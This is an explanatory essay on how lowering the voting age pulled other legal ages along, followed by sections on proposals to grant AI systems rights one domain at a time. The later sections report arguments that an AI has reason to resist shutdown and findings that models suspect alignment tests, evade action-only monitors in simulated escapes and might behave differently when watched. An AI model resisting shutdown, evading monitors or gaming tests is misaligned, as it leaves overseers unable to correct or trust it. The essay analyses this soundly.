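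States have since repaired some of the damage, but slowly. In a 1991 memo, *HB 52, child support for non-minors*, the Alaska legislator Fran Ulmer was still explaining to colleagues how the new voting age had led to a lower age of majority and so to a gap in child support. New York now has an age of majority of 18 but makes parents pay child support until 21, according to the Department of Defense's *Financial Management Regulation* (2022). In Connecticut, a divorce court can order parents to help pay for a child's education up to 23, as NCSL's *Termination of Child Support* explains. (NCSL is the National Conference of State Legislatures.)

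### Did the vote cause it?

The voting age and the age of majority may have fallen together because Americans had changed their minds about young people. Goldin and Katz think the Vietnam War was the main reason for both changes, and point out that some states lowered the age of majority before they ratified the Twenty-Sixth Amendment. Bailey's *More Power to the Pill* (2006) also describes the war as the catalyst. In the 1940s and 1950s, according to Smithsonian Magazine, most public discussion had treated young people as needing care, which made it hard to present them as independent citizens.

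Michigan is a useful test because the amendment gave 18-year-olds the vote there regardless of local opinion. Michigan's voters rejected lowering the voting age to 18 in 1966 and again in November 1970, but by July 1971 the state was preparing to give 18-year-olds the legal rights and duties of adults. Public opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in eight months, so the amendment probably had some effect of its own, at least on legislators.

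But the amendment bound every state, and several, including Missouri and Pennsylvania, still had an age of majority of 21 in 1974. Mississippi's general age of majority is still 21, though 18-year-olds have voted there for half a century. Lowering the voting age made a lower age of majority more likely, but legislators still had to choose it.

### Britain and Japan

In Britain, the proposal to lower the age of majority may have helped lower the voting age. In 1967 the Latey Committee, whose remit did not include voting, proposed a majority age of 18. A conference of MPs on electoral law then recommended a voting age of 20, but the government chose 18 for both. The House of Lords Library lists changing ideas about the age of adulthood among the main reasons for lowering the voting age.

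Parliament nevertheless left some ages where they were. Gay men could not legally have sex until 21, an age Parliament had set in 1967 and kept until 1994. The age for standing for election also stayed at 21 for 37 years after the voting age was lowered. In the committee debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the Conservative MP David Simmonds recalled winning a council seat at 22 under that rule, and said that governments eventually accepted that the mismatch with the voting age was inconsistent. Lowering the voting age can therefore create pressure to lower a closely related age, but the change can take decades.

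Japanese lawmakers deliberately linked the ages in their 2007 law on constitutional referendums, which let people vote in those referendums at 18 and required the government to review the ordinary voting age and the age of majority. When the age of majority fell to 18 in 2022, 18- and 19-year-olds lost the right to cancel contracts that their parents had not approved. Campaigners warned that pornography producers would exploit this, and within three months parliament had given performers of any age a right to cancel their contracts.

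The criminal law changed too. Japanese 18- and 19-year-olds stayed in the juvenile system, but prosecutors can now take more of their cases to adult courts, and newspapers may name them once they are charged. Silbaugh predicts losses of this kind. Yet Japan's legislators still decided several ages separately, even as they treated 18 as the new default. The reform that lowered the age of majority also raised women's marriage age, and drinking and smoking remained illegal until 20.

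### Countries that chose 16

Votes at 16 have had much less effect on other ages so far. Austria's 2007 reform also lowered the age for standing for parliament from 19 to 18, but the country's age of majority has not changed in the 19 years since, and its tobacco and marriage ages have gone up.

In Scotland, public opinion moved in the way Silbaugh would expect. The Electoral Reform Society reports that about two-thirds of Scottish adults opposed votes at 16 before the change and 60% supported them afterwards. But Scotland also raised its age of criminal responsibility, and in 2024 it stopped holding under-18s in young offenders' institutions. Courts might have become harsher instead if people who got used to 16-year-old voters had also come to see 16-year-olds as adults. Scotland is an imperfect test because Scots could already marry and make binding contracts at 16, so there were fewer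 ages left to lower.

Malta looks slightly more like a case where lowering one age pulled others down. It lowered its national voting age to 16 in 2018, and since 2024 16-year-olds have been able to become mayors. It also lowered the age of sexual consent from 18 to 16 in 2018, though it did so in a law on domestic violence.

People in Brazil have already made the argument that Silbaugh expects from prosecutors. In 2015 the lower house voted to let courts try 16- and 17-year-olds as adults for murder and some other serious crimes. Supporters argued that people old enough to choose a president were old enough to answer for a killing. Fear of crime was probably the stronger motive, and the Senate did not pass the change. But supporters could make the comparison with voting only because Brazil had lowered its voting age to 16 in 1988.

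### What so few cases can show

Six or seven countries are too few to settle the question. Their governments chose when to act, usually for reasons that also affected other ages, and the delay between changes ranged from none in Britain to 15 years in Brazil. Austria's age of majority could still fall. By 2020, four towns in Maryland had let 16-year-olds vote in local elections, but they are weak evidence because a town cannot change the state's rules on contracts or juvenile courts.

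The move from 21 to 18 also differs from a move from 18 to 16. In 1971 most 18-year-old Americans had finished school, and the army could draft the men, so in important ways adult life already began at 18. At 16 most young people are still at school and live with their parents. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child defines a child as anyone under 18, unless majority comes earlier, which gives governments a reason to stay at 18. The United States is the only UN member that has not ratified it, and its courts already try many teenagers as adults. Silbaugh's prediction is therefore more plausible for the United States than for Austria or Scotland.

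Silbaugh also relies on the history of women's suffrage. Nevada limited grand juries to qualified electors, so after women there won the vote, the state's supreme court held in 1918 that they could serve on grand juries too. Courts in several other states reasoned similarly about jury service. This is a good example of one right leading to another. But the rules that kept women out of public life mostly held them back, whereas a 16-year-old's right to be housed by her parents helps her. People who wanted equality for women had good reason to argue that the vote should bring other rights with it, but few supporters of votes at 16 want parents to be able to evict their children.

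The Nevada case also points to a risk that lawmakers can check for in advance. If a statute gives a duty or power to "electors", lowering the voting age automatically extends it to the new voters. The British bill would let 16-year-olds sign petitions to recall an MP, and the minister, Samantha Dixon, defended this by arguing that they should have the same rights and responsibilities as other electors. They would not become eligible for jury service, because jurors must be at least 18 as well as registered to vote.

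### Ages that are rising

Most legal ages fell together in the 1970s, but in some countries they are now moving in opposite directions. While Britain prepares to lower its voting age, it has raised the ages for marriage and for leaving education or training to 18, and is about to ban under-16s from social media. In the Parallel Parliament transcript, Holmes adds knives, fireworks and cosmetic procedures to the list and calls the combination contradictory. Opponents of lowering the voting age also cite these rising ages, according to the University of Leeds' *UK to lower voting age to 16*.

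These increases count against the idea that lowering the voting age simply pulls other ages down, because such a pull should have made the increases harder to pass. They also make it less likely that a single change in opinion about the young explains all the changes, since British politicians seem to trust 16-year-olds more as voters and less as customers. Those attitudes may be consistent, because most of the rising ages restrict someone who might take advantage of a teenager, such as a tobacco seller, an older husband or a social media company. Voting has no equivalent, although Silbaugh would say that political campaigns come close.

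The pull can also work upwards. Lord Udny-Lister wants to keep the British voting age at 18 so that it matches the minimum age for members of Parliament. According to the House of Lords Library, the political scientist Andrew Russell argued in 2014 that appealing to the age of adulthood was less persuasive for votes at 16 than it had been in 1969, because several other age limits had since risen to 18. A government that raises enough protective age limits may find it harder to defend a low voting age.

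### The campaigns' reply

Vote16USA replies that each age limit should be judged on its own merits. The experience of Austria and Scotland supports this more than Silbaugh allows, since both lowered the voting age and continued to judge other ages separately.

American campaigners have weakened this reply themselves. In a paper on local voting that Silbaugh quotes, Generation Citizen, the group behind Vote16USA, points out that 16-year-olds can drive, work, pay taxes and in some cases face trial as adults. If those facts help show that 16-year-olds should vote, a prosecutor can fairly cite their right to vote as a reason to try more of them as adults. Dixon's argument is safer because she refuses to compare the voting age with other legal ages.

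The record supports a narrower prediction than Silbaugh's. A lower voting age gives people a new argument for lowering other ages, and that argument is most likely to persuade legislators who already want a single age for adulthood. It is weaker where treaties and schooling keep the age of majority at 18. The American losses in child support and foster care came mostly from general laws that changed 21 to 18 across a whole code, often without anyone considering each protection separately. A legislature that lowers only the voting age can avoid that mistake by stating in the same act that parents' duties, juvenile courts and foster care keep their existing ages. A later legislature could repeal those guarantees, but it would have to do so openly.

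## Proposals to give AI systems rights one domain at a time

A 16-year-old who gains the vote keeps the protections she has had since birth, but an AI system has no such protections to build on, because American law treats it as something that people own and can switch off. No other country seems to have given an AI system an enforceable right either. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), American law has not settled whether an AI system is a product, a service or something else. A small group of philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists has proposed giving AI systems some entitlements and withholding others, while some American legislators are trying to make sure that AI systems never get any.

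### The American bans

By December 2026, four states had passed laws against AI personhood, the status that would let an AI system hold its own legal rights and duties.

**State laws on AI personhood, December 2026**

| State | Year | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | Forbids granting personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects |
| North Dakota | 2023 | Defines "person" to exclude AI, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects |
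| Utah | 2024 | Forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, animals, land, bodies of water and other things |
| Tennessee | 2026 | Defines "person" to exclude AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and machines |

Idaho's governor signed the first of these in March 2022 (LegiScan, *ID H0720*, 2022), eight months before ChatGPT came out. Tennessee's became law in April 2026, and the bill tracker FastDemocracy lists a vote of 93 to 2 in its favor.

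AI Frontiers counts all four laws as bans. The law professor Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, points out that North Dakota's law only defines the word "person" for reading the state's other statutes, and Tennessee's appears to work the same way. The original North Dakota bill would also have forbidden granting "any right personhood entails", which would have ruled out giving AI systems rights one at a time, but legislators removed that wording. So either state could still pass an act protecting some AI systems from, say, deliberate abuse, as long as the act named them and did not rely on the word "person".

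Utah's law is harder to interpret. The Utah Legislature (2024) defined legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual, or of a person other than an individual. This definition covers corporate personhood but leaves unclear whether having a single right counts as legal personhood. The law also bars animals from personhood, yet Utah punishes cruelty to them, so a protection without personhood seems possible. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which litigates on behalf of animals, called the law vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025). The case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

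These laws mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative. They take away nothing that AI systems had, and a later legislature could repeal them.

More bans may follow, as legislators in at least twelve states have introduced such bills since 2022. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 to 2 in March 2026, but it stalled in the Senate (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). An Ohio bill would bar AI systems from marrying, leading a company, owning property or bearing liability, according to the state's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025). Most sponsors have been Republicans, but a Democrat, Adrielle Camuel, is introducing a similar bill in Kentucky (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

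### The case for no rights

The early bans mostly targeted rivers and animals. Liebman quotes Tammy Nichols, who sponsored Idaho's ban, warning colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The newer bills focus on AI, and their sponsors have better arguments.

The best argument for banning AI personhood is about accountability. Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, worries that a company running self-driving cars could blame a crash on the car's software. Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* reports that he also wants companies to answer for what their chatbots tell children who go on to harm themselves. If a company could move its liability to an AI system with no money, an injured pedestrian would have no one to collect damages from. Tennessee House Republicans'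 *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) reports that the Tennessee sponsors pointed to companies that had appointed AI chief executives and to chatbots on election ballots.

Thaddeus Claggett, the Ohio sponsor, gives the religious reason that only humans are made in the image of God. He told reporters that a donkey able to speak would still not be a human. No discovery about AI could change his mind, which his critics see as a fault. But the law already gives newborn babies claims and immunities regardless of what they understand, so a status that depends on being human rather than on ability is not unusual. Corporations are the obvious difficulty, since they are legal persons but not human, though Claggett could reply that a corporation is a way of organising humans.

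Critics of the bans mostly share the sponsors' concern about accountability but doubt that the bans help. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* argues that courts can already hold several parties responsible for one harm, and that calling a chatbot a non-person will not stop a child from becoming attached to it. AI Frontiers would prefer narrow laws, such as a ban on AI voting or on marriage between humans and AI systems, which would apply the domain-by-domain method to prohibitions.

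The Regulatory Review objects that the bans have no expiry date. It suggests that Oklahoma could have required legislators to renew its ban after ten years, or to review it if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had changed. It cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. There is no agreed test for inner experience, so these estimates are not worth much as predictions, but they do show that people who know the technology disagree. A sponsor who is right about AI would lose little by having to renew the law.

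### Full rights

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza defended the opposite position, that an AI system equal to a person should have all of a person's rights, in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015). They argued that if one being deserves less moral consideration than another, there must be a relevant difference between them. Being built rather than born does not seem to be a relevant difference. An AI system that matched a person in everything that matters, such as feelings, plans and relationships, would therefore deserve the same treatment, and making it wait for the vote would be like making a competent adult wait.

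This argument is hard to fault for a system known to match a person, but nobody knows how to establish such a match. Schwitzgebel has since written about what to do in the meantime. In *Debatable AI Persons*, he imagines AI systems that have a 15% chance of being conscious persons and an 85% chance of being ordinary machines. If the law treated them as equal to humans, a rescuer would have to save two of them over one human. Because the two are of the same kind, there would be an 85% chance that she had let a human die to save two machines that felt nothing.

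Equality with humans would give AI systems a path to the vote, the right to quit their work and freedom from close monitoring. These rights would be dangerous if the systems' goals turned out to threaten people. AI Frontiers notes that a company can copy an AI system as often as it likes. If a company ran 50,000 copies with votes, they could outnumber the people who vote in an average British constituency.

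### Patchy rights

Schwitzgebel considers several compromises between full rights and none for AI systems that might be persons. Protecting these systems roughly as the law protects dogs would require little sacrifice from people, but if the systems were persons, it would let people enslave and kill them. Giving each system rights in proportion to the chance that it is a person has odder results. If that chance is 15%, a rescuer should save seven systems over one human, because 7 × 0.15 is 1.05, but should save the human over six systems. Someone who cheated such a system out of $1,000 and had to repay only 15% would keep $850, so courts could not simply scale down ordinary damages.

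He thinks patchy rights would be more workable, with these systems having full legal rights in some domains and none in others. One combination he mentions is full rights to speak and travel and full protection against assault, robbery and murder, but no right to reproduction, property, privacy or rescue. Humans could pause or modify a system against its will more readily than they may interfere with an adult human, but only through an official process.

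Policymakers would grant AI systems a right if denying it would badly hurt the systems and granting it would put people at little risk. Voting and reproduction are the easiest rights to justify withholding, because AI systems are easy to copy and many copies with votes could decide an election. The case for passenger limits on young drivers is similar, since it also depends on what a group might do.

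The domains are difficult to separate. Protection against robbery does little for a system that is not allowed to own anything. Schwitzgebel sees a deeper problem with denying AI systems property, because a being without property in a society based on it depends on others for everything and may become a slave in practice. But unlimited property would let a system that was good at trading securities become enormously powerful, so he suggests capping income and wealth at a "generously middle class" level.

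He is pessimistic about the idea. If these systems are persons, patchy rights would make them second-class citizens in an oppressive society. If they aren't, people would have made serious sacrifices and taken serious risks for nothing, and the limits on interfering with the systems would increase those risks. He prefers that nobody create such systems unless it is truly necessary, and he recommends patchy rights only if somebody creates them.

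A 16-year-old who can't vote has fewer rights than an adult, but she knows when that will end. AI systems with rights in only some domains would have no such date, because their rights would stay partial until someone worked out whether the systems were conscious, which may never happen.

### Contract, property and the right to sue

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving advanced AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs. Their main aim is to protect people. Corporations already have these rights. AI systems would qualify, whether or not they were conscious, if they could reason strategically, had goals that differed somewhat from people's, and had at least moderate power to act in the world.

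Under current law, they argue, a company and such a system would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. A company has good reason to switch off a system whose goals overlap with its own by 40% if it can replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The system can foresee this, and it can't pursue its goals once it is off, so it has a reason to resist. The table gives invented payoffs for such a conflict, with the humans' payoff first.

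**A prisoner's dilemma between humans and an AI system (illustrative numbers)**

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI system does not attack, the humans get a payoff of 5 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the system attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. So the humans attack either way, as does the system, and each side gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if neither attacked.

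Salib and Goldstein think that threatening to punish an AI system would hardly help, because it already expects to be switched off. They think a right not to be switched off would hardly help either, because humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems grew more powerful, and because it would benefit one side only at the other's expense.

Trade benefits both people and AI systems. For example, people might supply computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce, unlike a grand peace treaty, because a side that broke the treaty might leave nobody to sue it. Suppose trade is worth an extra 1 a year to each side for ten years. Lasting peace is then worth 13 to each side instead of 3, while attacking a peaceful partner is still worth only 5, because the attack ends the trade.

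With these numbers, however, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1 instead of 0. Trade makes peace stable once both sides expect peace, but something else has to make them expect it.

The argument also assumes that humans will have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on surgery. But this shows only that an AI system would gain something by trading with people. It might gain more by taking their land and power stations, depending on how strong it was and how well people could defend themselves.

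Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems rights and duties in nearly the reverse of the order in which children get them. In England, a ten-year-old can be prosecuted years before her contracts bind her. The two would begin with contracts and property, because the law can usefully impose duties on an AI system only once it owns something it could lose. They could not copy the rule that makes minors' contracts voidable, because nobody would have reason to trust a promise that the AI system could cancel at will.

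The package does not include the right to vote. Even so, AI Frontiers points out that it could help a rogue system accumulate wealth and influence, though a sufficiently powerful system might do so without legal rights. It favors small trials first. Some evidence may emerge without trials, because the existing bans don't address whether someone can set up a company, which is a legal person, and have AI agents run it.

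### The ship and the river

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, start from practical problems rather than from consciousness or conflict. Their paper, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treats personhood as a bundle of obligations, some owed by the entity and some owed to it, that a community puts together to solve such a problem. The community can separate the obligations, much as property law lets a tenant live on land that only the owner can sell. One of their phrases for the result is "sanctionability without suffrage", meaning that courts could punish an AI system that had no vote.

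They illustrate the first kind of obligation with ships. If a ship damages a harbour and its owner is hiding behind foreign companies, the victim can sue the ship itself, and a court can seize and sell it. An AI agent might one day earn enough to pay for its own servers and keep running after its owner died. If it then harmed somebody, a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software.

The Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017, is an example of the other kind. The local Māori people regard the river as an ancestor to which they owe care, and the law recognised that relationship without anyone claiming that the river was conscious. Leibo and colleagues imagine a family that consults an AI model of a dead grandmother for decades, until the great-grandchildren feel that they have duties towards it.

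In the scheme proposed by Leibo and colleagues, an AI system's status depends on which obligations it is useful to assign and on collective recognition, rather than on any fact about the system. This makes the scheme flexible enough that one AI system could remain property while a similar one held rights. It also leaves little room for saying that a community has got it wrong. If an AI system could suffer but nobody found it useful to protect it, an observer who believed in moral facts would call that a mistake. Leibo and colleagues deliberately set such questions aside.

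The comparison with ships has a practical weakness too. Arresting a ship works because there is only one of it and its owner usually wants it back. Losing one copy might barely affect an agent that had copied itself to several countries. Leibo and colleagues recognise that a court needs a stable way to identify an AI system before it can hold the system to any obligation, and they suggest registration or cryptographic identities.

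### Degrees of legal capacity

European lawyers already have a concept for holding some rights without the rest, which German law calls *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*, or partial legal capacity. An unborn child in Germany, for example, can inherit if it is later born alive, but it can do almost nothing else in law. Diana Mocanu's *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems* (2022) uses this concept to argue that personhood comes in degrees. On this view, the law could give an AI system a few legal capacities without deciding whether it is a person in general.

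Claudio Novelli's *Legal personhood for the integration of AI systems in the social context* (2022) focuses on the purpose of giving AI systems legal personhood. He thinks the strongest reason for it is to spread the cost of harms that nobody could have predicted while making sure that victims are paid. He also considers letting AI systems make contracts and hold financial assets, which they would need to pay anybody. Maynard and Claggett want to keep this liability for harm away from AI systems. Whether Novelli's version would let companies escape liability depends mostly on how much money the law made them put into the system before it started work.

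These proposals would let the law add capacities gradually, but a more able system would not necessarily get more of them. In *Artificially Intelligent Persons* (2021), Nadia Banteka proposes a sliding scale on which the more autonomous, aware and intentional an AI system becomes, the more restrictive the law should be in giving it rights and duties as a legal person. This is the reverse of how the law treats children, who gain capacities as they mature.

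Banteka's scale, which gives fewer rights to AI systems with more autonomy and awareness, seems perverse next to the Gillick test, under which a child's growing understanding earns her more say. It makes more sense next to the rules for driving and guns. A simple program that can only reorder printer paper can safely have the power to make contracts, since anyone can predict how it will use that power. A system that sets its own plans could use it in ways its makers never imagined. But if autonomy and awareness also make a being matter morally, the scale would give least to the systems with the strongest claim. The scale is easier to accept for powers, such as making contracts, than for protections.

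### The developer as guardian

Applying the law of childhood most literally would make an AI system a legal minor and its developer the guardian. Unlike most legal persons, children have protections without matching duties, which is roughly what someone worried about AI welfare would want for AI systems.

Under New York law, a parent neglects a child by failing to provide adequate food, shelter or supervision when able to. For an AI system, electricity and computing power would presumably be the equivalent of food and shelter. New York also treats serious, lasting damage to a child's emotional health as a possible sign of abuse, so a guardian might have to show that its training methods did no such damage. The guardian would also have trouble offering the system to customers, because the state bans most employment under 14, with exceptions for child performers and fruit picking.

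The law can't use age to decide when an AI system stops being a minor. Companies often replace a model within a year or two, long before it could turn 18, and some models can write legal briefs in their first month, which no infant can do. A court or legislature would have to choose some other event to end an AI system's minority.

Guardianship answers the accountability objection better than independent personhood would, because a human or company stays responsible. New York makes parents liable when a child over ten deliberately damages property. In a 1978 case about a father who had let his 16-year-old ride a motorcycle, the state's highest court held that parents must protect other people from a child's careless use of a dangerous instrument. A developer that gave its system control of a robotic arm would be in a similar position.

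The weak point in making a developer its model's guardian is the developer's conflict of interest. Few parents live off their children's work the way Jackie Coogan's mother and stepfather did, but developers routinely make money from their models' work. The law would probably need an independent guardian, or at least a judge who could hear complaints made on the system's behalf.

**What each proposal would grant an AI system**

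| Proposal | Claims | Liberties | Powers | Immunities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwitzgebel's patchy rights (one version) | Protection from assault, robbery and murder; no rescue or privacy | Speech and travel; no reproduction | No vote; no property, or property up to a cap | No pausing or modification without an official process |
| Salib and Goldstein | Performance of contracts; compensation for wrongs | Using its own property | Making contracts, selling property, suing | Its owner could no longer take what it earned |
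| Leibo and colleagues | Care, where a community values the system as it might an ancestor | Set case by case | Making contracts, for some systems; no vote needed | Set case by case |
| A minor with its developer as guardian | Upkeep and protection from harm | Few until its minority ends | Contracts it can cancel | Most contracts cannot bind it |

Novelli's and Mocanu's proposals would mostly add powers, and Banteka's scale would shrink every column as a system became more autonomous.

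### What developers already do

While legislators and scholars argue about law, the AI company Anthropic has made some small changes on its own. In August 2025 it let two of its Claude models end conversations in its chat application when a user was persistently abusive or kept asking for harmful material. The model is meant to do this only as a last resort, after trying to redirect the conversation, and not when the user may be about to hurt themselves or someone else. The user can start a new conversation at once. Anthropic said that it did not know whether Claude had moral status, but that the model had shown apparent distress in tests and that the measure required few resources.

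In November 2025 the company promised to keep the weights (the stored numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it releases to the public for as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they expressed, but it did not promise to act on those preferences.

The closest thing to a staged plan is Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document published in January 2026 that describes how the company wants the model to behave. Anthropic says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases. For now, the company asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, including decisions to correct the model or shut it down. Giving AI systems high-stakes powers that people could not take back would, in Anthropic's view, be a much larger step that calls for great caution.

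None of this gives Claude a legal right. Anthropic permits Claude to end a conversation and could withdraw that permission at any time. Nobody could sue on the model's behalf if the company deleted the weights. The plan to extend autonomy resembles a graduated driving licence, except that the company that trains the driver also runs the test and profits from the driving. The company therefore has a reason to grant the model autonomy too early on tasks that customers will pay for, and perhaps no reason to extend freedoms that would benefit only the model.

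Other developers want to avoid the question. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued in *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025) that companies should not design systems that appear conscious, because users would start demanding rights for them. He called work on AI welfare premature and dangerous. Schwitzgebel also wants companies to avoid building systems whose status is in doubt, but he worries that the systems might really be persons. Making a chatbot sound more like a machine could satisfy Suleyman, who worries about what people believe, but it would do nothing to reduce Schwitzgebel's doubt.

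## Whether capability should decide which rights an AI system gets

Anthropic plans to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows, and several legal proposals would also give AI systems more rights as they become more capable. Children gain liberties and powers in roughly that way, but they lose protections as they mature.

### Protection for the least able

A newborn can do almost nothing, so the law protects her more fully than at any later age. Her parents' duties lessen as she learns to look after herself. A rule that protected an AI system only once it became capable would reverse this order. It would give a highly capable system extensive protection even if it felt nothing, and give none to a small experimental program that could feel pain but could not hold a conversation.

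In *Beyond Tools and Persons*, Ning and Ding (2026) come close to this. They sort robots and AI systems into three tiers by how deeply each engages in computing, the physical world, social life and thinking. Factory robot arms and diagnostic programs, in the lowest tier, would face strict product safety rules and get no rights. Companion robots and AI tutors would get some protection against arbitrary deactivation. Only future systems that set their own long-term goals would get limited legal personhood.

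Ning and Ding base the protections for companions on the role a system plays in someone's life, so regulators need not decide what it feels. A cleaning robot can become an old man's main companion without any change to its design. Ning and Ding cite research showing that people grow attached to social robots within weeks and can be distressed by losing one. That is a good reason to stop a company from switching the robot off without warning. But this rule mainly protects the old man, so the law could give the claim to him. A system that worked in a data centre and never talked to anyone would have no such protection, however badly someone treated it.

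An alternative to judging by capability is to protect whatever can be harmed. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Basic Rights for AIs* argues for this by comparison with children, whom the law protects from abuse without giving them full autonomy. It borrows the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's question about animals, "can they suffer?" Its model is Article 5 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which forbids torture and cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. An AI system could have that protection without the right to own property or vote.

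The law could also protect an AI system without making it a legal person. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, point out that the law everywhere treats animals as objects and still forbids cruelty to them. The drawback is that people owe this duty to each other, not to the animal. In Hohfeld's terms, a beaten dog has no claim, and nobody can sue on its behalf if the prosecutor does nothing.

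The harder problem is that nobody knows which AI systems can be harmed, if any can. Nobody doubts that a baby feels pain, because she cries and has the same kind of nervous system as adults who can describe their pain. A chatbot that writes "I am in pain" learned those words from people's writing, and its developer could train it to deny being in pain.

Alexander and colleagues are more hopeful. Developers design these systems, so researchers can check their design against the leading theories of consciousness. They think this check may be easier than deciding whether an asylum seeker has a well-founded fear of persecution. They add that the drafters of the 1951 refugee convention disagreed profoundly about who counts as a refugee, yet produced a definition that officials still use. But the drafters all knew that refugees could suffer, whereas an AI system could satisfy every other theory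 of consciousness and still feel nothing if consciousness requires a living body.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on how burdensome the protection is. Letting a chatbot leave an abusive conversation burdens almost no one, so even a small chance of harm could justify it. The Center for Reducing Suffering also suggests audits of how companies train their systems and limits on experiments that might cause suffering. Those would be more burdensome, partly because researchers looking for dangerous behaviour may need to put a model under stress. Two people who put the chance of harm at 1% and 30% could easily agree that chatbots should be able to leave abusive conversations, but disagree about limiting the experiments.

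Capability still has some bearing on protection, since a system with plans for next year probably has more to lose from deletion than one without. Capability can therefore help show how a system might be harmed, but it is a poor condition for giving the system any protection.

### Uneven abilities

Competence matters more for liberties and powers, and the case for separate thresholds may be stronger for AI systems than for children. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how well the company's agents did its own research work in October. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

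If a manager had to trust the agents with all of this work or none of it, a pass mark of 40% overall would let them write the serving code, which they fail at three times out of four. A pass mark of 50% would stop them from monitoring training runs, which they do fairly well. A separate pass mark for each kind of work would avoid both mistakes.

These figures come from one company's research tasks, so they don't directly measure whether an agent can manage money. A success rate also leaves out part of what a doctor looks for in a Gillick assessment. A 14-year-old who realises that she hasn't understood the risks can ask the doctor to explain again, but a 79% success rate doesn't show whether an agent can tell which of its attempts failed.

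The figures also change quickly. The agents' overall success rate was 23% in March, half what it was in October. A law that listed approved models could be out of date before it came into force, so it would have to specify a test instead, and someone would have to keep repeating it. Ning and Ding would reassess a system after a major software update, after a long period of use such as 12 months, or when users reported that their relationship with it had changed significantly. Reassessment could move a system down as well as up. Children rarely face this kind of reassessment. A 16-year-old who gains the right to consent to surgery, for example, does not have to qualify again at 17.

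Opponents of staging can use the same unevenness as an argument against it. If skill at monitoring is such a poor predictor of skill at coding, skill at agreeing refunds may be a poor predictor of skill at negotiating a lease. Hamilton's difficulty with medical consent, where stitches and chemotherapy call for different abilities, would then arise within every domain. A legislature could not write thousands of thresholds, but it could write a few for the decisions where mistakes do the most harm and leave the rest to whoever is responsible for the system, as parents decide most things for a seven-year-old.

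### When the system suspects a test

Separate thresholds need tests that people can trust. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, which evaluates AI systems, report that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Tests of teenagers' reasoning may have had a similar problem, if Fischer and colleagues were right that the tests were too easy to reveal differences between 16-year-olds and 25-year-olds.

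The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, found a different problem. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

An AI system's suspicion that it is being tested damages tests of how it will behave much more than tests of what it can do. A learner driver knows the examiner is watching, but the test still shows whether she can park, because knowing about a test doesn't give anyone an ability they lack. The test can't show how she will drive once the examiner has gone, since she can behave well for forty minutes. A system might fail a capability test on purpose, but it would have little reason to if passing earned it something.

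The 96% figure also doesn't show how the model would have behaved if it had not suspected a test. Its suspicions were correct. If it suspected a test just as often in ordinary use, it might behave the same way in both settings, and the tests would be a fair guide. The danger is that a system could tell tests from ordinary use and behave differently in each.

Someone could instead watch the system in real use, much as a probationary licence lets the police judge a new driver on the road. AISI's results cast doubt on this method too. Recent models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and when testers told them to escape from weak simulated enclosures, they more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these findings, concludes that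 many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

So passing a test could reasonably justify giving an AI system a power whose main risk is incompetence, such as filing a routine tax return. Where the main risk is bad intent, lawmakers would do better to limit the damage the system can do. Graduated driving licences seem to work mainly by limiting the damage new drivers can do.

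### Copies

Giving a 16-year-old the vote adds one person to the electorate, and nobody can quickly produce more 16-year-olds. Rushworth's description of a single vote as a grain of sand depends on this limit.

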